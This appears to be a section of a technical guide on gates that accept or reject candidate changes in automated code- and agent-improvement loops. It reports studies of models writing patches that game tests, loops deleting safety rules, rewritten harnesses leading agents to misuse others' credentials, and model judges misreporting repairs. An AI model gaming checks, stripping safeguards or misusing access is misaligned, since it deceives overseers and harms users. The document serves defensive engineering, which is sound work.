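The researchers also tested how much a cautious rule misses, using DS-1000, a set of data-science programming questions. Language models produced 288 modified harnesses, and only two passed the rule, which relied on 48 tasks for each group of candidates. When they reevaluated the candidates on 56 other tasks, between 26% and 39% met the same target, depending on how the models had generated them.

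Those percentages overstate the number of missed improvements because, unlike the rule, they make no allowance for chance. The researchers therefore ran more tests on the three rejected candidates with the strongest results and confirmed one, with an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on those tasks. The rule had rejected this candidate because it required a gain of 5 points from the failed tasks. The estimated gain was 14.6 points, but the data were enough to be confident of only 3.8.

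### Safeguards that no metric shows

A Pareto gate can't detect a loss that none of its metrics measures. Suppose a payment program checks that an amount is positive when a customer submits a form, and again before it saves the payment. If a candidate change deletes either check, a test that sends a negative amount still passes because the other check catches it. The shorter program is slightly faster, so the gate would accept the change. But a later mistake in the remaining check would let negative payments through.

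*Masked Erosion* (So and colleagues, October 2026) studied this loss of redundancy in the experiment mentioned earlier, where a gate accepted three deletions in a row. The researchers ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of them, they themselves proposed deleting one safeguard each round, so the results show how gates respond to such deletions, not how often real proposers attempt them.

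In one environment, an agent's notes contained login details belonging to several people, and four rules discouraged it from using the wrong ones. The rules labelled each note with its owner, required the agent to check the details against the requester's own, required it to check the account after logging in, and forbade acting for anyone else. The researchers measured misuse under all 16 combinations of the rules. For the main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of the first two rules was enough to keep misuse at or below 5%.

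A deletion is masked if the agent stays below that limit both before and after it. Masked deletions caused new misuse in 1.6% of runs on tasks that tempted the agent, compared with 42.2% for deletions that removed the last effective protection. A batch of 40 tasks contained about four tempting ones, so a gate that checked for misuse would detect a masked deletion only about 6% of the time.

Six loops then ran under each gate. A greedy gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions. The Pareto gate on two halves of the tasks accepted 44% and left two of its six loops without effective protection. The table compares some of the other gates. The weaker model is Qwen3-30B, and the starting version solved 40% of ordinary tasks.

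| Gate | Loops that lost protection | Misuse with the weaker model | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 48% | 36% |
| Greedy, no new misuse in the batch | 1 of 6 | 40% | 41% |
| Greedy, no new misuse in 120 extra runs | 0 of 6 | 21% | 44% |
| Greedy, safe with any one rule removed | 0 of 6 | 4% | 37% |
| Strict paired test | 0 of 6 | 0.4% | 39% |

The second and third gates treat misuse as another metric that must not get worse. With enough runs, this kept every loop safe under the original model, but one more deletion would have made five of the six final versions unsafe. The weaker model relied mainly on the labels showing who owned each note, so it was much more likely to misuse credentials when those labels were missing. Under two stronger models, the gates differed by only about 2.5 points. The weaker model also solved only about 5% of ordinary tasks, so these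 results apply mainly to operators who move a harness to a cheaper model without retesting it.

The strict paired test rejects small apparent gains, including real ones. It did well here because deleting a rule brought little real benefit. With 40 tasks, it accepted an edit that truly raised the success rate by 0.075 only 8% of the time, while a greedy gate accepted it 96% of the time. Relaxing the significance level from 5% to 20% raised the test's acceptance rate for that edit to 54%, but the test then accepted 17% of masked deletions.

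Strictness also fails when a safeguard makes the agent fail ordinary tasks. In a second environment, the agent deleted stale files for a simulated computer service and had to ask the owner before each deletion. Some owners were set up never to reply, so the agent failed those tasks if it followed the rule. When this affected 15% of ordinary tasks, the paired test protected all six loops with batches of 20 tasks but none with batches of 40.

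Removing the rule really did help the agent finish more tasks, and the larger batch had enough data to detect the gain. Before these runs, the researchers had predicted that the paired test would start to delete the rule when it prevented the agent from finishing 20% of tasks with batches of 20, 9% with batches of 40, and 3% with batches of 120. Their runs with 120 tasks agreed in direction but drew repeatedly on the same 60 tasks, so the 3% figure is less certain. Adding test tasks is the usual remedy for noise, but here it let the loop delete safeguards that blocked fewer and fewer tasks.

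One remedy is to freeze the safety text so that the loop can't edit it. This preserved every rule in four loops where a model otherwise rewrote the harness freely, and those loops had the highest success on ordinary tasks of any free-rewriting loops. Their misuse rate under the weaker model was 1.9%. In the file-clearing environment, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six loops safe but lowered success by 5 points.

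Freezing protects only the text that someone has identified as a safeguard. One of the four final versions added advice elsewhere against extra account checks. Three GEPA runs that scored only task success left the credential rules unchanged, but two of them rewrote the notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored details. The original model still obeyed the rules. The weaker model misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one version and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the starting harness. These are few cases, but checking only the rules would not have found the problem.

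The other remedy is to test each candidate with one safeguard removed at a time, and keep it only if every reduced version is still safe. None of the six loops with this gate lost its protection, and they did about as well on ordinary tasks as the greedy ones. The gate reduced performance far more in the file-clearing environment, where keeping three rules lowered success by 35 points. It checks whether a safeguard is present but not how well its wording works, and in all three loops with free rewriting it allowed one of the rules to be weakened.

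Developers can apply the same idea to ordinary code. For the payment program, one test would switch off the check on the form and confirm that the check before saving still stops a negative amount. A second test would do the reverse. Deleting either check would then make one test fail, so the gate would detect the loss.

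## How can mechanical and judged checks be combined in one gate?

A test can confirm that a program still rejects a negative payment after one of its two payment checks is turned off, but it can't determine whether the new code is readable or does what the user meant. Many gates therefore combine mechanical checks, which a program decides, with judged checks, which a person or a model decides.

### What each kind of check misses

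A mechanical check gives the same verdict on the same code every time, apart from timing noise and the occasional unstable test, and an argument in a code comment cannot change that verdict. But it covers only what somebody thought to check. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for patches that would pass the tests without solving the task. At least one wrong patch passed on 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, the benchmark that engineers had spent 404 hours repairing. One such patch added a security option for untrusted arguments that rejected only the two arguments in the tests.

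Anyone reading that patch would probably have noticed the two hard-coded arguments. A judged check can cover the whole change, including faults that nobody predicted, but its verdicts are less stable. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that model judges are sensitive to the model, task format and prompt design. Text inside a patch can also sway the judges. Rajan cites a study in which a model judge detected malicious repair patches with only 55.4% accuracy.

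Judges can fail even on questions that a program can settle. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), a model merged conflicting changes to Java code and a model judge assessed the results. The judge accepted four of the five results that failed a structural check, although the code did not parse.

Some developers let only programs block a change. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a harness with 188 machine-checkable rules. One forbids the core code to read the system clock directly, so that tests give the same result at any hour. Three models from different vendors can also review the code, but their review is optional and can't block a change. This keeps the gate repeatable, but the programs can't decide whether the code matches the intent of the specification beyond what the rules cover.

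### The arithmetic of requiring both

Suppose a test suite and a model judge each accept 30% of bad changes, and the tests reject 5% of good changes while the judge rejects 20%. If their errors are independent, a gate that requires both to accept a change accepts 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of bad changes and rejects 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 24% of good ones.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on the candidates. Here is what happens to 400 candidates, of which 100 are good:

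| Rule | Good changes kept | Bad changes kept | Good share of what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| Judge alone | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Both must accept | 76 | 27 | 74% |
| Either may accept | 99 | 153 | 39% |

It is more reasonable to assume that tests and readers make errors independently than that two model reviewers do, because tests and readers tend to miss different things. A reader would notice a lookup table that passes the tests, and the tests would catch an off-by-one error that looks fine to a reader. The assumption fails when the same misunderstanding shaped both checks. *TDD-Agent* (2026) examines an agent that writes tests along with its code. In most of the agent's failures, the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's hidden ones.

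In the worst case, the judge accepts all 90 bad changes that passed the tests and still discards at least 15 more good ones, which is worse than having no judge.

Each additional check that can block a change adds false rejections, just as each additional metric does in a Pareto gate. A gate with many checks therefore needs a rule for which ones can block.

### Blockers and scores in FrontierCode

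FrontierCode, which Cognition released in June 2026, is the most fully described public example of such a rule. It is a benchmark, so it grades finished patches and doesn't run a loop, but a loop could use the same grading as its gate. As Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the 150 tasks from projects they look after, and spent over 40 hours on each. The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria, which use six methods:

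| What the criterion covers | Method | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Run hidden tests | A program |
| Other code still works, and the change builds and follows style rules | Run a command and require exit code 0 | A program |
| The agent's own tests are meaningful | Run them on the old code, where they must fail | A program |
| The change solves a problem with many valid solutions | A model adapts the tests, which then run | A model, then a program |
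| The change stays within its task | Limits on files and size, sometimes a model's view of where the edits fall | A program, sometimes a model |
| Code quality | A model scores the change against a written instruction, with a pass mark | A model |

Each criterion is either a blocker, which a patch must meet for a maintainer to merge it, or a non-blocker, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

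Suppose a rubric gives 40 points for solving the problem, 30 for leaving other features intact, 10 for staying in scope and 20 for readability, and only readability is a non-blocker. A correct patch that is hard to read scores 80. A readable patch that breaks another feature would score 70 on a simple total, but FrontierCode gives it zero, so good style can't make up for a bug. In a loop, if every candidate scores zero, the scores don't show the proposer which came closest, a problem GenProg's users also had. The developer can avoid this by showing the proposer which visible checks failed, and by using the weighted score only to rank candidates that pass every blocker.

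Blockers can also cover design. One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to standard error and is used throughout the project. Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line of each long warning and wrote the remaining lines straight to standard error. The output is identical, so ordinary tests wouldn't catch this. The patch fails a blocker because a later change to `LOG_WARNING()` would affect only the first line of each message. The objection is sensible, but another maintainer might have merged the patch and fixed it later. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had merged. Writing the criterion down in advance holds every patch to the same standard, but it doesn't settle who is right.

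Scope limits require the least effort of the six methods. They define which files a patch may change, must leave alone and must delete, and can cap the number of changed lines, the net growth or the number of files. In a loop, such a limit would stop a candidate that edits the tests or the timing code. It may also block a correct fix that needs to change a file nobody expected.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, makes conflicts between criteria more likely because it adds criteria for thoroughness. If the request names a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both. A tight limit on size or files would penalize the agent for doing so, so the rubric's writers have to make the two criteria agree.

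### Tests that must fail on the old code

Agents often add tests to their patches, but a test that passes whatever the code does is worthless. FrontierCode's check for this, which Lu and colleagues call "reverse-classical", runs the agent's tests on the code as it was before the patch and requires them to fail. The check needs no model, gives a clear result, and would catch an assertion such as `assert 1 == 1`.

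The idea resembles the fail-to-pass criterion of SWT-Bench, a 2024 benchmark for generated tests. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) defines a fail-to-pass test as one that fails on the faulty code and passes on the developer's fix. FrontierCode's check covers only the first condition. The second is hard to require of an agent's tests, because they may call functions that exist only in the agent's own solution.

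That creates a loophole. Suppose the agent moves the sorting function to a new name and adds one of these tests:

```python
# fails on the old code because the old code drops repeats
assert sort_list([2, 2, 1]) == [1, 2, 2]

# fails on the old code only because sort_numbers doesn't exist there
assert sort_numbers([1]) == [1]
```

Both tests fail on the old code, so both would satisfy a check that looks only for failure, even though the second has nothing to do with the bug. A gate should therefore record why a test failed and count the failure only if the test got a wrong result, not if it hit a missing name or a compilation error. For a new feature whose function doesn't exist in the old code, the developer can add a version that returns nothing and run the test on that.

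A test that fails for the right reason may still allow a wrong fix. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) sorts such fixes into four kinds:

- The patch hides the symptom, for example by suppressing a warning.
- It repairs one stage of a process and leaves the same fault in later stages.
- It returns a stored answer for the test's input.
- It changes a comparison in a way that satisfies the tested boundary case only.

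Wu and colleagues add that a test may cover only one example of the requirement, and that running a line of code doesn't check its result.

A good reproduction test can lead an agent to stop early. In *SWE-Doctor* (2026), a simple repair agent solved 74 issues using its own way of reproducing bugs, and 71, 71 and 73 when that was replaced with each of three specialised test generators. In one case where the generated test was valid but the agent still failed, it edited a single file, saw the test pass and submitted half a fix. The differences in the totals could be chance, but they give no sign that a single better test leads to better repairs. In a gate, the reproduction check is best used to decide whether to add a new test to the suite, since passing it is only weak evidence that the patch is right.

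### Tests that a model adapts

Fixed tests reject correct code that uses a different name or error message, as the pylint and Django examples showed. FrontierCode handles this with a tool named mutagent, which uses a model to make small edits to the tests or the application code so that they fit the names and structure the agent chose. The adapted tests then run as usual.

The last step is mechanical, but the result depends on a model's judgment of which differences matter:

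```python
# original test
assert sort_list([2, 2, 1]) == [1, 2, 2]

# harmless adaptation: the candidate uses another name
assert sort_numbers([2, 2, 1]) == [1, 2, 2]

# harmful adaptation: the expected answer has changed
assert sort_numbers([2, 2, 1]) == [1, 2]
```

The last version would accept the original bug. A model could write it in good faith if it took "each value once" as another valid reading of the task. Aggarwal and Hu found that loosening even a sound test lets more patches through. Editing the application code is riskier still, because a model may accidentally fix the candidate while "aligning" it, and the gate would then pass a program that nobody will ship.

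In Rajan's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote new tests for SWE-bench Verified tasks, each meant to block a known wrong patch. When Rajan ran the tests on the correct patches, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result failed. In a re-check of six of these failures, the causes included errors in the tests, such as a wrong import path and an assertion that reversed the documented behaviour.

A model judge then decided whether each test blocked its wrong patch. Of the "yes" verdicts that could be checked by running the code, 31 were right and 30 were wrong. In one run, the judge reported seven of eight tasks repaired, but execution confirmed only one. Writing a new test is harder than renaming a function in an old one, and newer models would do better, so mutagent's error rate is probably much lower. The experiment still supports running every new or adapted test on a solution known to be correct.

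FrontierCode's tasks come with reference solutions, which make that possible. An improvement loop usually has only the incumbent, which has the flaw the loop is trying to fix. The developer can still impose two limits. First, the model may change names and imports in the tests but not inputs or expected values, which a program can verify by comparing the original and adapted files. Second, the adapted tests for behaviour that already worked must still pass on the incumbent when the old names are restored.

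### Quality control and the 81% claim

Before a FrontierCode task goes into use, its author tests whether the rubric is too lenient or too strict. The author acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and looks for an incomplete solution that passes. Then the author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and if it fails, the rubric is too strict. Cognition's agent, Devin, looks for further ways to cheat. The author also writes four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%, to show that the score separates good work from mediocre work. Finally, an experienced lead and a Cognition researcher review the task.

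For version 2.0, Cognition audited the prompts, criteria and reference solutions more strictly. In 80% of the tasks, the reference now differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. One automated audit found a security vulnerability in a merged change. A developer who treated merged changes as the correct answers would have built that vulnerability into the gate's reference solution.

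Lu and colleagues describe their 81% improvement over other benchmarks in two ways. They report an 81% lower rate of false positives, meaning wrong solutions that pass, than SWE-Bench Pro. They also report 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks, and they define misclassification to include correct solutions that fail. The two claims can imply very different total error rates. If a benchmark wrongly passes 10% of patches and wrongly fails another 10%, cutting only the wrong passes by 81% reduces the total error from 20% to 11.9%, while cutting both kinds by 81% reduces it to 3.8%.

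The comparison also uses a weak baseline, which any careful rubric should beat. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, that benchmark grades a patch only by whether the new tests now pass and the old ones still do, and OpenAI's audit later found many of its tasks broken.

The larger doubt is that Cognition did the count itself. It sells Devin and trains its own coding models, so it has a commercial interest in the benchmark's reputation. It has a good reason to keep the tasks private, since models could otherwise train on them, but this prevents outsiders from repeating the count. The direction of the claim is easy to believe, given the 40 hours of work per task, but we have only Cognition's report for the 81% figure.

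The current scores don't suggest that Cognition has tilted the benchmark towards itself. SWE-2, whose name continues the company's own series of models, came third among the eight models that Cognition lists on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
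| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 32.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

The figures for the two Fable models come from Anthropic's November announcement, which Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* summarises. The other figures are Cognition's.

A score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of the patches, and probably somewhat more, cleared every blocker, because a failing patch scores zero and a passing one scores at most 100%. The score is therefore not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition reports the pass rate separately, and that runs which looked up a solution online score zero, so part of the gate depends on how the agent worked.

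Scores fell sharply between the versions. Version 2.0 has larger tasks, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines, but it also has 43% more blocking criteria, so some of the drop may come from correct patches that wrongly fail a blocker. Cognition also lists each model at whichever reasoning effort scored best, which slightly inflates all the scores through the optimizer's curse.

### Pass marks on a model's opinion

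FrontierCode's quality criteria require a model's score to reach a threshold. A threshold turns a vague opinion into a clear decision, but small errors in the score can reverse that decision. Suppose a judge rates patches out of ten, the pass mark is seven, and repeated ratings of the same patch have a standard deviation of one point. A patch that deserves 7.5 fails 31% of the time. Averaging five ratings cuts that to 13%.

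A proposer can get a substandard patch past the judge by resubmitting it with trivial changes. A patch that deserves a six has a 16% chance of passing on any one reading, but an 82% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The gate should store its verdict on each change and apply it to near-copies. The developer also has to reset the pass mark after any change of judge or prompt, because one model may give a seven to a patch that another would give a five.

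Averaging can't correct a judge that values the wrong things. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges with choices that developers had made while working. Each developer had seen two AI-written answers and picked one, in one of three settings: code completion while typing, chat, and edits to a highlighted passage. The researchers showed the judges about 500 pairs from each setting, each pair in both orders. Judges often changed their verdict when the order was reversed. Even among the verdicts that stayed the same, the best judge in each setting agreed with the developer only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance.

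To find out why, they had a model rate each pair on qualities such as clarity and error handling, then estimated how strongly each quality predicted the developers' choices and the judges'. Eight qualities had significantly different weights for developers and judges. In completions, judges gave too much weight to functional completeness and too little to explicitness. In chat, they preferred longer explanations, while developers wanted shorter answers that fitted their own problem. In one completion about stock prices, the developer chose the version that wrote out the first day as a special case. Of the eight judges with a consistent verdict, five chose the more compact version.

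Developers don't always agree with each other. On a sample of 30 pairs per setting, a majority vote of annotators matched the original developer's choice 67% to 83% of the time, so no judge could have come close to 100%. Picking a snippet is also a different decision from merging a patch, and models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are no longer the best available. In a loop, though, even a modest difference between the judge's preferences and the developers' matters, because each round rewards the proposer in the same direction. Over hundreds of accepted changes, a judge that undervalues explicit code would produce a compact codebase that its developers dislike. Before giving a judge the power to block patches, a developer can test it on changes the team has already merged or rejected.

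### A worked gate

Take a loop that repairs and speeds up a small library, including the sorting function. Before the run starts, the library's owner writes down what each function must do and, for a known bug, a test that fails on the incumbent because of that bug. The proposer can't edit any of the checks, and neither can the reviewing model. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) gives the reason: a model that changes the criteria for its own result removes the independence of the control. Candidates then go through these checks in order:

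| Check | What the proposer can see | If the candidate fails | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only permitted files changed | The list of files | Discard it, but send a request to change a test to a person | Harm inside a permitted file |
| 2. Build, style rules and visible tests | Everything, with full error messages | Discard it | Code that fits only those tests |
| 3. Held-out tests | Only "pass" or "fail" | Discard it | Faults that no test covers |
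| 4. Comparison with the incumbent | The metric, but not the tasks | Discard it | Losses that no metric measures |
| 5. The proposer's own tests | It writes them | Drop the tests and go on | Tests that repeat the author's mistake |
| 6. Review by a different model | The written requirement, but no verdicts | Discard it if the objection is proved, otherwise ask a person | Errors that author and reviewer share |
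| 7. A person | The decision | Discard it | Human inconsistency |

The file check comes first because the later checks run the candidate's code, and a candidate that changed the timing code or the test settings could fake their results. For the same reason, the gate runs the tests in a clean copy without a network connection. Up to this point, the gate rejects any candidate that fails a check, because a program can decide these checks with little compute and the same way every time.

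The held-out tests combine features, use longer lists than the visible tests and switch off one safeguard at a time. They report only a pass or a fail because more detail would help the proposer fit them, but this also makes false rejections harder to spot. In the comparison with the incumbent, the bug's own test must change from fail to pass. If the target is a noisy score, such as speed, the gate needs a statistical acceptance rule.

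A candidate gets no credit for passing the proposer's own tests, because those tests may repeat a mistake in the candidate's code. If one of these tests fails on the old code for the right reason, the owner decides whether to add it to the suite. This takes some of the owner's time, but a wrong test in the suite would block every later correct fix.

The model review comes late because it is the least reliable step and the most expensive of the automatic ones. The reviewer sees the requirement and the change in a new conversation, without the author's reasoning. It must support each objection with an input on which the candidate fails, and the gate then runs the candidate on that input. Even then, the reviewer may expect the wrong output and object to the honest fix because it keeps repeated numbers. The gate therefore discards a candidate automatically only if the result breaks a rule the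 owner wrote down in advance, for example that the output must have as many items as the input. The gate attaches complaints about style or readability to the change as non-blocking notes, because judges and developers disagree most about those qualities.

Every other objection goes to a person. In the earlier example, 185 of the 400 candidates pass the tests, and the judge objects to 82 of them, 19 good and 63 bad. If the judge's objections are final, the loop rejects the 19 good ones. If a person reads the 82 and decides correctly, the loop keeps 95 good changes and 27 bad ones, so the good share rises from 74% to 78%. A reviewer as strict as METR's maintainers would still accept about 13 of the 19. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. When a generated test fails on a new change, several models rate how likely the failure is to reveal an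 unexpected bug, and people see the ratings and the reasons.

A person also decides on any change that can't be undone, such as one that deletes stored data or sends money, whatever the checks report. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* recommends the same for irreversible effects that are hard to check. The gate's mistakes on other changes can be fixed with a revert if somebody notices them.

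In the sorting example, the file check discards the candidate that weakened the test. The held-out lists catch the lookup table, the special case for 2, 2, 1 and probably the two-pass version. If they miss the two-pass version, the reviewer might still expose it by proposing the input 4, 3, 2, 1. But if the owner's written requirement mistakenly called for each value only once, every step would accept a function that drops duplicates, and a user would have to report the fault.

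*Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of quality problems in AI-written code, recommends much the same order, with fixed rules first, then tests, models, and people. It also advises rerunning every applicable check on a candidate repaired after a late objection, since the repair can introduce a new fault. None of the papers it covers evaluated the full sequence, so nobody knows how often the steps fail together.

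The owner can estimate that for a particular loop by reading a random sample of accepted changes, and of discarded ones, which no other step looks at again. A small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Even if 20 sampled accepted changes are all good, as many as 14% of all accepted changes could still be bad.
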